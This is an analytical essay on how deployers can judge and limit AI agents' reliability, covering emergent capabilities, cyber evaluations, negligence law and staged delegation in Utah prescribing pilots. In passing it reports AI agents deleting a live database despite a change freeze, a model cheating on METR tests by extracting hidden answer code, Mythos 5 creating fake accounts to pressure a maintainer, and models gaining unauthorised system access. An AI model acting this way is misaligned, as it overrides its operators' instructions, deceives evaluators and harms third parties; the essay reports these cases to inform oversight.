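In July 2025, Replit's AI assistant deleted a customer's live database after the customer had ordered a freeze on changes, and Replit's chief executive apologised. The customer was the deployer because it had put the assistant to work on a live system, but Replit had built the assistant and largely determined which restrictions customers could place on it.

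Rabanser and colleagues argue that testing could have found the weakness before release. Testers could have reworded the instruction not to delete the database, or placed it in different tasks, and checked whether the assistant still obeyed. They could also have graded failures by severity.

That is plausible, but easier to say in hindsight. The study did not test Replit's assistant, and nobody has published how often it ignored such instructions. If it did so only once in 1,000 sessions, a customer with an ordinary budget could have tested carefully and still not seen it happen.

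The customer could have asked easier questions that didn't require predicting the assistant's behaviour, such as whether its account could delete the live database, whether there was a separate copy for development, and whether anyone had recently restored a backup to check that it worked. Programmers asked these questions long before AI agents existed, because people also delete databases by accident. If the platform offered no way to separate the live data, the customer could have found that out and kept valuable data off the platform.

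So the customer probably could not have known that the assistant would delete the database, but could have known that it was able to.

### Which evidence carries over best

This ranking puts first the evidence that is likeliest to hold in a deployer's own use.

| Rank | Evidence | Why it carries over | What can spoil it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tested limits on what the agent can access or do | They hold whatever the agent attempts | A bug, or a permission nobody noticed |
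| 2 | Checked results from the deployer's own live work | Same agent, tools and customers | Too few cases to reveal rare failures |
| 3 | Tests on a random sample of the deployer's past cases | Realistic mix of requests | Wrong answer keys, or an agent that recognises the test |
| 4 | Other deployers' records with the same version | Real use, often in large numbers | Different access, or unreported failures |
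| 5 | Public benchmarks of similar work | Independent, and comparable across models | Different tasks, instructions and tools |
| 6 | The maker's reputation and earlier models | Some habits of training and disclosure persist | Large differences between models |
| 7 | The agent's account of what it would do | Sometimes reveals a misunderstood rule | Behaviour that doesn't match the answers |

Every rank applies only if the agent's configuration has not changed. Gao's system accordingly keeps the old verdict on file but excludes it from current reports if the evidence behind it no longer matches.

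The third and fourth ranks could arguably be swapped, because other deployers' records could be the only useful data on a very rare failure. But a deployer can check its own sample, which it usually can't do with other deployers' records.

The table also understates the usefulness of a maker's reputation. For a deployer, a maker's willingness to report failures is probably more informative than a short list of failures, because a maker that has disclosed nothing may have safer models or may not have looked for problems. AISI and Anthropic published detailed accounts of Mythos 5's behaviour, and OpenAI published its own model's underperformance.

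The agent's stated confidence score for a finished task is different from its account of what it would do. The deployer can compare these scores with actual results to measure their discrimination, which is how well they separate good refunds from bad ones. If the scores do separate them, they belong with the second or third rank, because the deployer has tested them on its own work.

### The case for delegating ordinary work

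Much of this evidence comes from conditions that few businesses would create. AISI removed safeguards and gave the models difficult security challenges, some with no apparent solution. A refund agent, by contrast, usually has an easy way to finish its task and no reason to attack anyone.

A broader search also suggests that serious incidents are rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases, separate from AISI's, in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, reviewed the 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and found no other incident as severe. All four had happened in security tests from one outside partner, where a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. The evidence is limited because Anthropic was examining its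 own models, the transcripts came mostly from tests and training, and an earlier, smaller search had missed a case. The search also did not cover errors such as wrong refunds. Still, it suggests that the worst behaviour occurs mostly in unusual settings that a deployer can avoid.

For ordinary work, a deployer often doesn't need to predict individual cases. If the retailer's agent gets 1 per cent of refunds wrong and the errors are independent, it will make about 170 to 230 wrong refunds in 95 per cent of months. The resulting losses of $14,000 to $18,000 vary less than most of the retailer's other costs. The retailer can't predict which refunds its clerks will get wrong either, and they make twice as many errors.

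The deployer can also choose which tasks to delegate. Benchmark designers include hard tasks because easy ones would not distinguish between models, so GPT-5.5's failure on a fifth of the airline tasks is weak evidence of how it would handle a routine return with a receipt. A retailer can give the agent routine returns and leave the difficult ones to its clerks.

In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier version of their study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan consider how they could be wrong. They think that, at least for autonomous work with high stakes, an agent needs 99.9 to 99.999 per cent accuracy before it stops mattering whether its errors are predictable. They therefore reject the objection that 99 per cent is good enough for such work even if the errors are completely unpredictable. They also note that reliability would reach 100 per cent in about three years if it kept rising in a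 straight line, but they don't expect this because they think going from 99 to 99.9 per cent will be about as hard as going from 90 to 99.

Their standard for high stakes does not count against the refund agent, since a wrong refund costs $80 and the retailer bears most of the loss. The case for delegating seems sound for work like this, where losses are small, the deployer can measure them, and software prevents the agent from doing anything much worse. That case doesn't extend to letting the agent search every customer's account.

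The budget also depends on the errors being independent. If the agent began to misread the returns deadline after an update, it could make the same mistake on thousands of refunds in a month, and no one could have predicted this from its steady record before the update.

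## Capabilities nobody predicted in general-purpose systems

An update can bring new abilities as well as new mistakes. If a vendor improves a retailer's refund agent by replacing the underlying model, the new model might also be able to write programs, search for passwords or work unattended for a day, though the retailer requested none of this. An emergent capability is an ability that appears in a larger or newer model and that nobody predicted from earlier ones. Such capabilities are a problem for deployers, who designed their tests and permissions for an agent without them.

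### Why an ability can look new

When an agent does something for the first time, the ability may be emergent, but there are other common explanations, and a deployer could have discovered each in a different way.

| Explanation | Example | What would have given warning |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had tested the old model properly | The test software kept erasing the model's notes | Better tests of the same model |
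| The scoring hid gradual progress | An agent that finished nine steps out of ten scored zero | Partial credit |
| Someone added a tool | An agent that drafted emails can now send them | A review of the tool |
| The new model has an ability that nobody forecast | An agent that never found a way into a network now always does | Tests of the new model before the switch |

A model can have substantial abilities that tests miss. In July 2026 OpenAI looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. The official test software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compressed the history instead, the same model's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, according to IT之家's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), a Chinese technology news report.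 Deployers often change the software around a model, so they can bring out such abilities without any update from the vendor.

### The dispute over emergence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) popularised the term "emergent" for abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have, so that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On some tasks, such as three-digit arithmetic, models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size and then improved sharply.

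Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how answers were scored. Suppose an answer has ten digits, a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, and only a perfect answer counts. The model's chance of getting the answer right is *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the expected score rises from 0.1 per cent to 11 per cent to 60 per cent. When the researchers rescored arithmetic answers by how many symbols were wrong, the improvement looked smooth. Wei and colleagues had already warned that strict scoring could have this effect.

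Long agent tasks have the same property. UK AISI built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. An agent with an independent 90 per cent chance of completing each step would finish the whole attack in 3 per cent of attempts. At 99 per cent, it would finish in 72 per cent. In the tests, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished, while Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 on average and finished three times in ten. Someone who saw only the finished attacks would have thought the ability appeared suddenly.

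Schaeffer and colleagues were probably right about many of the early examples, but this doesn't help deployers much. A smooth measure gives warning only if somebody chose it and tracked it beforehand. Harm can also appear as suddenly as a jump in the strict score, because an intruder who completes 31 of the 32 steps may still have stolen nothing.

### What forecasters can and can't predict

Developers can forecast fairly well how much a model's average error at predicting text will fall with more training. It is much harder to turn that into a forecast about a particular ability, such as breaking into a network.

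Forecasters can also extend a trend. One popular measure is the time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Researchers estimated in 2025 that time horizons were doubling about every seven months. Extending this trend requires reliable measurements, but METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models, had trouble getting one for GPT-5.6 Sol. The result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating, which it detected more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

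A model may behave well in a small test and still fail in use, simply because it then receives many more requests. An ordinary test runs each request once and records a pass or a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates each request's elicitation probability, which is how often the model would misbehave if it answered that request repeatedly. Jones, Tong and colleagues found that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of requests.

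Suppose the worst of 100 refund requests leads to a disclosure once in 10,000 tries (10⁻⁴), and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 100 tries (10⁻²). The exponent has halved, and if it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in requests, the worst of 10,000 will lead to a disclosure once in ten tries (10⁻¹), and the worst of 100,000 about once in three. The real method assumes this kind of pattern but fits a line to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

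Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000 requests. Their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure 86 per cent of the time. Over a wider range of settings, their forecasts for the worst request were within a factor of ten 72 per cent of the time, and too low 34 per cent of the time.

This is a real improvement on the rule of three, which doesn't take near misses into account, but a retailer would find it hard to copy. The researchers mostly read the probabilities directly from the model, which a customer renting a model often can't do. Estimating a chance of one in 10,000 by repetition instead takes tens of thousands of runs for each request. The method also assumes that the requests in use come from the same mix as those in the test. Most importantly, it forecasts how the same model will handle more requests, so it can't be used to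 predict how the next model will behave.

### The Zero Energy network

In December 2026 AISI published results from its hardest simulated company network, Zero Energy. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it had no weak path built in for models to find. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. A security firm helped, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

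AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the simulated network on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Constantin reports 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its simulated networks. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

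The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The results therefore don't show that someone using the public version could break into a real company.

Other tests make the change look less sudden. The security company Irregular gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra challenges, graded by difficulty, on real software and hardware.

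| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14 per cent | 63 per cent |
| Medium | 15 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Hard | 17 per cent | 39 per cent |
| Elite | None | None |

These figures, from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, show a large improvement, but GPT-5.6 Sol already had some ability. Both models also did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so even specialists' labels were a poor guide to how difficult a challenge would be for a model.

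Whether the jump was emergent depends on who was predicting. AISI's staff had expected their network to last longer. But before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", a level in its risk framework that covers novel attacks on hardened targets without human help. The announcement gave deployers who read it some warning that the new model might be a far better attacker, but not that it would get into AISI's network every time.

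### What the old model's record was worth

Imagine a company that ran an office agent on GPT-5.6 Sol for months, found it reliable, and then upgraded to GPT-6.2 Astra.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy were sound evidence about that model only. Even 1,000 failed attacks would not have ruled out GPT-6.2 Astra's success, because a confidence bound applies only to the system tested. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which gives a lower bound on its success rate of about 78 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence and under the same favourable conditions.

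Evidence that a model can do a job probably carries over to its successor better than evidence that it can't do something else. If the old model filed invoices correctly, a more capable successor usually will too, and the company can check this easily by running old invoices through both. Evidence of inability goes out of date much sooner, because developers are working hard to remove inabilities. It is also easy to rely on without noticing, since few companies write down that their agent is safe partly because it isn't capable enough to misuse its account.

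An agent's past conduct is only partial evidence of how it will behave after its model is upgraded. In Järviniemi and colleagues' simulated security challenges, GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. If a company's agent behaved well for months in office work, where it had little reason to attack anyone, that is still some evidence that the upgraded agent will behave well there. Greater ability does not cause harm by itself, and most companies that upgraded presumably noticed only better work. But if the upgraded agent did misbehave, it could do far more damage than before, and the old record contained no information about that added risk.

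### How generality strains each standard

Each of the standards for relying on people and machines depends on the person or machine having a bounded role, such as an airline pilot's one profession or a pressure sensor's one function, but a general-purpose model has no such boundary.

| Standard | What it relies on | How a general-purpose agent strains it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeability in negligence | Kinds of harm that a reasonable deployer would anticipate | New abilities add kinds of harm that were not worth considering a year earlier |
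| Care in choosing an agent | A record of competence at this work | The record belongs to an older model |
| Command responsibility | Information that points to coming crimes | A report about one model may or may not be a warning about its successor |
| Engineering codes | A written function and controlled changes | Nobody can write down every function, and the vendor controls the changes |
| Tests of failure rates | A sample from the mix of cases | The mix keeps growing |

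Sampling past requests is the first method to fail when an agent is general-purpose. A retailer can test a refund agent on 400 requests drawn at random from last month's traffic, because next month's requests will probably be similar. A company that gives 500 employees a general office agent can also sample last month's requests, but its employees will find new uses for the agent, especially if it works well. Once it has drafted a few contracts well, someone will ask it to negotiate one. These new uses change the mix of tasks, so the sample goes out of date even if the model stays the same.

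An update changes an agent that has already been tested. If the agent is general-purpose, the deployer can't repeat every test because it never had a complete list. Repeating the tests for known uses is worthwhile, but it won't reveal an ability the deployer never thought to look for.

New abilities can also make an old permission dangerous. Suppose a company lets its agent write and run short programs to tidy spreadsheets, on a computer connected to the office network. This is harmless if the model can only rearrange columns, but a model that can build its own attack tools could use the same permission to reach the payroll system. An aircraft manufacturer has to check whether the old safety analysis still applies when it modifies a certified aircraft, but the company may never make a similar check because it hasn't modified anything.

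### The argument from known unpredictability

A deployer whose agent does something astonishing will want to tell the court that nobody could have predicted it. One argument aims to remove that defence:

1. Deployers know, or should know, that general-purpose agents sometimes do things nobody predicted.
2. Negligence law asks whether the deployer could have foreseen the general kind of harm, and doesn't require it to have foreseen how the harm would come about.
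3. Therefore a deployer can't excuse a harm by showing that the agent's behaviour was a surprise.

This argument resembles Abungu's case against developers, but it depends only on what deployers know, not on the developers' choice of an unpredictable design.

The premise about knowledge is now hard to dispute. Replit's assistant deleted a live database in 2025, and in December 2026 NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* warned that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". A small business may have read none of this, but a court could decide that it should at least have known that agents behave unexpectedly.

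The premise about the law is mostly right in Britain, where the Post Office lost *Hughes* over an explosion that nobody expected. It is less reliable in the United States, where a claim can still fail because the chain of events was unexpected.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Someone who knows that an agent may surprise them has not foreseen any particular kind of harm, because "something will go wrong" covers everything from a misspelt name to a death. The factory owner in *Doughty* knew that accidents happen around molten cyanide, but still won the case because nobody suspected an eruption.

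The argument also needs the premise that the access a deployer gives an agent shows which kinds of harm it could do. For example, an agent that can open customer accounts can disclose their contents, and one that can delete files can delete the wrong ones. With this premise, the argument holds for any harm within the agent's access, however strange the reasoning that led to it.

Surprise may still be a good defence for harm outside that access. Suppose the retailer's software restricts the agent to one customer's account, but the agent finds an unknown flaw in the database and copies every account. The retailer could say, as the factory did, that nobody suspected this. The defence is weaker after Zero Energy, but AISI had told those models to break in, and nobody had asked the refund agent to. A court could reasonably accept the defence from an ordinary shop and reject it from a bank that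 had read the same reports and kept its agent on the same network as its payment systems.

### Whether every deployment becomes negligent

Many agents do useful work and make fewer errors than the people they replaced. It would therefore be absurd to call every deployer negligent just for using one, even if all deployers know that agents are unpredictable and surprise is no excuse.

Foreseeable harm is not enough to prove negligence. The cricket club in *Bolton v Stone* won even though it could foresee that a ball might hit someone, but it had decades of matches from which to judge the chance. When the harm would come from an ability that nobody has seen, a deployer has no failure rate to use for *P*, the probability of harm in the Hand formula.

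A better reply is that a deployer can limit the harm an agent does even if it can't predict the agent's behaviour. The probability of harm, *P*, can't be more than 1, so the Hand formula never requires a precaution that costs more than the worst harm the agent could do.

Suppose ordinary software lets the refund agent repay each order only once, to the original card, and never for more than the customer paid, and that one request in ten should be refused. The agent's worst possible misuse of its power to pay would be to approve every request. At $80 a refund, the 2,000 it should have refused would cost 2,000 × $80 = $160,000 a month, ten times the expected loss from its ordinary errors. If an alarm stops the agent after one day of approving nearly everything, the worst loss falls to about $5,300. As long as the software works, a new model can't raise these figures, so the retailer can rely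 on them without knowing anything about the model.

Limiting an agent's access does not prevent every harm, because the agent can still fail to do what it should. An agent confined to the hospital's booking screen can leave an urgent patient off the list, and the refund agent can refuse customers who are owed money. An agent that can send messages can also persuade people to do things it lacks the access to do itself. Mythos 5 set up fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer, and an office agent might get a payment made by writing to the accounts department in a manager's name.

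The limits can also fail. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026, usually by basic means such as exposed credentials. A deployer should therefore assume that an agent has access to everything it could reach using anything it might find, such as a password left in a shared folder.

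These gaps weaken the reply but don't defeat it. It works well for the refund agent, whose possible payments are few and easy to list, but badly for an agent that runs its own programs on a connected computer and writes to anyone in the company. The deployer of that agent can't use limits on its access to bound the harm, or use tests to estimate the harm's probability, and might well be negligent to leave the agent unsupervised. This applies to a much smaller group than all deployers, and it doesn't seem absurd to hold that group to this standard. Some useful agents do need wide access, so restricting it would make them less useful, and a company that doesn't restrict it will have to spend more on monitoring.

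### Rane's presumption against high-stakes use

In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane would put most of the burden on developers. People predict each other's behaviour fairly well because they share bodies, experiences and culture. They apply the same instincts to AI systems, which are trained to sound reasonable, and the instincts mislead them. For example, when Anthropic let its model Claude run a small office shop, Claude stocked metal tungsten cubes, which no human shopkeeper would have put in a vending machine. Rane concludes that the law should not expect ordinary users to foresee what an AI system will do. The companies that build these systems are best able to foresee harm, because they have the data, time and computing power to investigate. The paradox is that they also have the least reason to try, because they gain little from looking for dangerous behaviour and even less from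 publishing it.

Rane's remedy is to make courts start from two presumptions. They would presume that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour, and that nobody should use AI for decisions with a significant possibility of harming people. Those "creating and using" a model could rebut these presumptions with evidence:

- published analyses of how the model behaves, including how it fails;
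- tests by independent outsiders on a representative sample of actual uses;
- data and code that let others verify the tests, if necessary in confidence;
- a review whenever someone wants to use the model for a new purpose.

The approach resembles an existing rule, *res ipsa loquitur*, which lets a court infer carelessness when the thing that caused an accident was under the defendant's control. The word "using" means that the approach also covers deployers. In Rane's example, a hiring tool has learned to reject student athletes and people from one postcode. The employer that bought it shares responsibility for making sure its recruiters don't treat the tool as a sensible colleague. The employer might train them, have a person read the same applications, or decide not to use the tool.

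The proposal gives developers a needed reason to look for problems, but some of its facts are out of date. Rane writes that the main developers do not publicly reveal any testing of how their models could go wrong. However, OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol before release, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of their own models' misconduct. Rane's suspicion still has some support, because METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's communications and legal staff to approve its summary.

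Rane may also overestimate what developers can foresee. In the same article, Rane accepts that even a system's creators often can't explain its behaviour, and that the exact cause of a fatal crash involving one of Uber's self-driving cars remains unclear. Developers can learn more than their customers about how a model generally behaves. But they can't test for a danger that arises only when a customer connects the model to a particular payroll system, because they don't know the system exists.

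For the same reason, the claim about users is convincing for some people and not for others. A pedestrian can't be expected to know how a driverless car will treat jaywalkers. But a hospital that puts an agent in charge of its surgery schedule, though it may know less about the model than the developer does, knows more about which patients the agent could harm and which accounts it can open.

The evidence on Rane's list includes a representative sample of uses, which no developer could honestly supply for a general-purpose system as a whole, though a hospital could supply one for its own bookings. The required review for new purposes is sensible, but a new model should trigger it too. The company that moved its office agent from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra kept the same purpose and changed everything else.

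The list's most serious omission is a standard for the results. A developer could meet every item by publishing every test, letting outsiders verify the data, and revealing that its model books one urgent patient in 50 into the wrong week. The hospital would still have to decide whether that error rate was acceptable. If its overworked schedulers lose track of one patient in 20, a presumption against using the agent could leave patients worse off while everyone waits for the evidence.

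## Granting authority in stages and withdrawing it

A deployer can start an agent under close supervision, count its mistakes, and relax the supervision if there are few. For example, a hospital could use a scheduling agent before it has evidence that the agent can work alone, by having a nurse approve each booking. Two pilot programs in Utah apply this approach to prescribing drugs.

### Acne treatments in Utah

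In autumn 2026, Nolla Health launched a pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues new prescriptions for acne without an office visit. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it is issued. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily after they are issued. From then on, a physician checks a sample every week. The pilot covers only adults and excludes severe acne, and the system can choose only from pre-approved treatments applied to the skin.

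By the rule of three, if a system handles 100 patients without a serious error, the upper bound on its serious error rate is about 3 per cent. After 500 such patients, the bound falls to about 0.6 per cent. At that rate, there would be 60 serious errors if 10,000 people later used the system.

Whether that suits acne depends on which errors count as serious. A poorly chosen cream will usually irritate the skin or do nothing, and the patient can stop using it, so a much higher rate of such mistakes might be tolerable. But some acne creams carry warnings against use in pregnancy, and 60 prescriptions that ignored those warnings would be hard to defend. Asking patients about pregnancy and blocking those creams where the warning applies would protect patients better than reviewing another 500 prescriptions.

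The second stage also works only because acne creams act slowly, so a physician who notices a bad choice the next day can still cancel it. Canceling the next day would be too late for a drug that can do serious harm with the first dose.

Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of its system's recommendations in real cases. The other recommendations weren't necessarily wrong, because two dermatologists may choose different creams for the same patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* therefore calls for companies to publish how often human reviewers disagree with the AI and how often they disagree with each other. Companies should also publish the results that triggered each move to a new phase.

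Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, points out that Utah can waive its own rules for the pilot but not federal ones, and asks whether the system needed approval as a medical device. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's 2026 agreement with Nolla (*Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*), the state does not endorse the technology, and Nolla can't use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical or medical harm.

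### Renewing 192 other drugs

An earlier Utah pilot lets Doctronic's AI system renew prescriptions that a clinician has written. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets higher thresholds than the acne pilot.

| | Acne pilot | Renewal pilot |
|---|---|---|
| A physician approves beforehand | First 100 patients | First 250 patients |
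| A physician reviews afterwards | 500 patients | Next 1,000 patients |
| Later checks | A weekly sample | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals, monthly |
| Upper bounds after each of the first two stages, if that stage has no serious errors | 3 and 0.6 per cent | 1.2 and 0.3 per cent |

Higher thresholds make sense because the renewal list includes blood thinners. Wrongly renewing one could contribute to a fatal bleed, and wrongly refusing to renew one could contribute to a stroke. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law, counts the physician reviews among the pilot's meaningful safeguards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

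But the patients are spread over 192 drugs. If one patient in 100 takes a particular blood thinner, about 12 of the first 1,250 patients will take it. Even if the system handles all 12 correctly, the upper bound on its error rate for that drug is about 22 per cent. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports a stricter version of the threshold, in which physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. This version is better, but the class that contains the blood thinners also contains aspirin, so simple aspirin renewals could make up much of the 250.

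The draft agreement lists benchmarks for each phase but gives no pass marks, so a system could move to the next phase just by reaching the required number of patients. A system that approved every request would also do very well on one of the benchmarks, the share of eligible requests that the AI approves.

The pilot has moved cautiously. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reports that after about three months a clinician still had to authorise every request, and nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated its system's disagreements with clinicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. An outside team found potential weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit.

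Utah's medical board worried that the AI would authorise refills without the necessary oversight. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) answered that a physician approves every renewal in the first phase. That is true, but the later phases are meant to remove that approval.

### Delegation envelopes

Utah's stages depend mainly on how many patients the system has treated. A deployer can also vary an agent's authority with the action. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, call the set of actions an agent may take without asking its "delegation envelope". An action belongs in the envelope if it fits the task, relies on acceptable evidence, follows a permitted method and falls within the agent's authority. An agent often can't be certain of all this, so the required probability depends on severity:

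P(all four conditions hold) ≥ α(*R*),

where *R* is the severity of the action and the threshold α never falls as *R* rises. In their example, a travel agent may hold a new fare by itself if the trip is domestic, the cabin is the same and the price rises by no more than $200. It has to ask a person before changing an international trip.

Armesto and Kolb offer a framework without experiments, and they leave α to the deployer. One simple way to set it is to compare the risk of acting with the cost of asking. If a wrong action loses *L* dollars and a human check costs *c*, acting alone is cheaper only when the probability that the action is right exceeds 1 − *c*/*L*. With the retailer's $1 checks, this gives:

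| Action | Loss if wrong | Required probability | Agent's authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund of $20 | $20 | 95 per cent | Pays alone |
| Refund of $60 | $60 | 98.3 per cent | Asks a clerk at first, pays alone later |
| Refund of $500 | $500 | 99.8 per cent | Asks a clerk |
| Opening another customer's record | $50,000 | 99.998 per cent | Never |

The agent got 1 per cent of its 400 test refunds wrong, but the upper bound on its error rate is 2.3 per cent. At that rate the expected loss reaches $1 on a refund of about $43, so a cautious retailer might let the agent pay up to $40 alone. Suppose clerks then check 2,000 refunds at random and find 20 wrong. The observed rate is still 1 per cent, but the upper bound falls to about 1.45 per cent and the limit rises to nearly $70. If the observed rate stayed at 1 per cent, more checks would bring the limit close to $100, but the agent would have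 to make fewer mistakes to go beyond that. These limits assume that errors are no more common on large refunds and that the clerks catch them all.

The retailer can't use the same method to justify letting the agent open other customers' records. It would need about 150,000 such cases without an error to show that the agent is right 99.998 per cent of the time, so a flat ban is more practical.

Armesto and Kolb also warn that an agent can combine permitted actions into something forbidden. A company may allow an employee to draft a payment or to approve one, but not to do both for the same payment. An agent limited to $40 per refund could pay out $200 in five refunds, so the limit has to apply to the total refunded on an order.

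### When permission should lapse

The retailer should withdraw its permission when the vendor changes the model or somebody adds a tool, because the test record then describes a different agent. The retailer also needs to watch the mix of cases. If the agent mishandles every gift-card order but no others, and gift-card orders rise from one in 20 to one in five after Christmas, its failure rate will rise from 5 to 20 per cent.

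An alarm can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for. In deVadoss's simulation, when an agent's failure rate suddenly rose from 2 to 20 per cent, his monitor raised the alarm every time, after an average of 55 tasks, or about two hours of the retailer's requests. When the rate rose from 2 to 8 per cent, the monitor raised the alarm within the next 1,000 tasks in only 45 per cent of runs. Real alarms will often be slower, because the simulation revealed each failure immediately, while a customer may take weeks to complain.

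A deployer should therefore also set an expiry date for the agent's permission, so that someone reviews it even if no alarm has sounded. Nolla's pilot, for example, ends on 5 October 2027. deVadoss compares this kind of permission to an aircraft's airworthiness certificate, which remains valid only while the owner maintains the aircraft properly. He argues that if a regulation required deployers to file an expiry date, running an agent past it could count as negligence in itself. A claimant would then not have to prove that a careful deployer would have stopped.

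Approval for a single action can lapse too. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review. It approves one for $4,800, but before the money moves, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200, so the approval is no longer valid. The paper's system records the facts behind each approval and checks them again just before payment. In a scripted replay of 42 cases, it found 15 approvals that later events had invalidated, stopped 14 of the actions in time and compensated for the other. The replay compared it with a system designed never to recheck, so the results show how the method works, but not that it beats ordinary checks at the time of payment.

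### Returning after a withdrawal

Most deployers that withdraw an agent will want to fix it and try again. Each new test gives a bad agent another chance to pass by luck, and deVadoss compared three ways to deal with this. A deployer can halve the permitted chance of a wrong approval at each retest, use the same test each time, or use alpha-investing, which keeps a budget of permitted error that shrinks with each test and grows when an agent passes.

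His simulation put agents through 24 returns, each with a 400-case test and a maximum failure rate of 5 per cent. On average, seven agents in ten were acceptable and failed 2 per cent of the time. The rest failed exactly 5 per cent of the time, which made them only just unacceptable.

| Method | Acceptable agents approved | Runs with at least one wrong approval |
|---|---|---|
| Halving | 21 per cent | 1 per cent |
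| Same test each time | 94 per cent | 23 per cent |
| Alpha-investing | 92 per cent | 34 per cent |

Halving prevented nearly all wrong approvals, but it rejected four in five acceptable agents. After enough halvings, an agent must pass all 400 cases, and one that fails 2 per cent of the time would do so about three times in 10,000. When deVadoss instead made the unacceptable agents fail 8 per cent of the time, all three methods rejected almost all of them, so halving's strictness had no benefit.

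Alpha-investing limits the share of approved agents that are unacceptable, which deVadoss says is arguably what a regulator cares about. In this simulation, repeating the same test did slightly better on that measure too, but it offers no guarantee, and wrong approvals become more likely as bad agents keep returning.

Longer tests would ease the problem. With 2,000 cases, an agent that fails 2 per cent of the time would still be approved about nine times out of ten under halving, even at its twenty-fourth return. Five times as much testing may not be worthwhile for refunds, where an agent that fails slightly more often than the limit allows does little extra harm, but a hospital has more reason to do it.

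### What the fallback costs

Withdrawing an agent also has a cost, because someone else must do the work. Suppose the agent fails at rate *p*₁ after it deteriorates, the fallback fails at the lower rate *p*₂ and costs *f* more per task, and each failure costs *L*. Withdrawal then saves money only if

*f* < (*p*₁ − *p*₂) × *L*.

A regulator or manager who counts only failures will favour withdrawal however large *f* is. In deVadoss's simulation of the rise to 20 per cent, switching to the fallback cut failures from about 220 to 41. But when each failure counted as a loss of 1 and each task done by the fallback as a loss of 0.2, switching raised the total loss from 220 to 229.

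Suppose a clerk costs the retailer $5 more per refund than the agent does. Clerks get 2 per cent of refunds wrong, and each error, by a clerk or the agent, costs $80. If the agent's error rate rose to 8 per cent, switching to clerks would prevent $4.80 of losses per refund, slightly less than the extra $5. At 20 per cent it would prevent $14.40, and the retailer should switch. If the agent instead began to disclose someone's data once in 1,000 requests, the expected loss would be $50 a request, and the retailer should stop the agent immediately. The retailer therefore needs a separate alarm threshold for each kind of failure.

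The comparison also holds only if the retailer still employs the clerks. A retailer that has dismissed them can't withdraw its agent at a reasonable cost, and clerks who haven't handled refunds for a year will probably get more than 2 per cent of them wrong. Keeping a few difficult refunds for clerks every week would preserve some of their skill.

### Easy early cases

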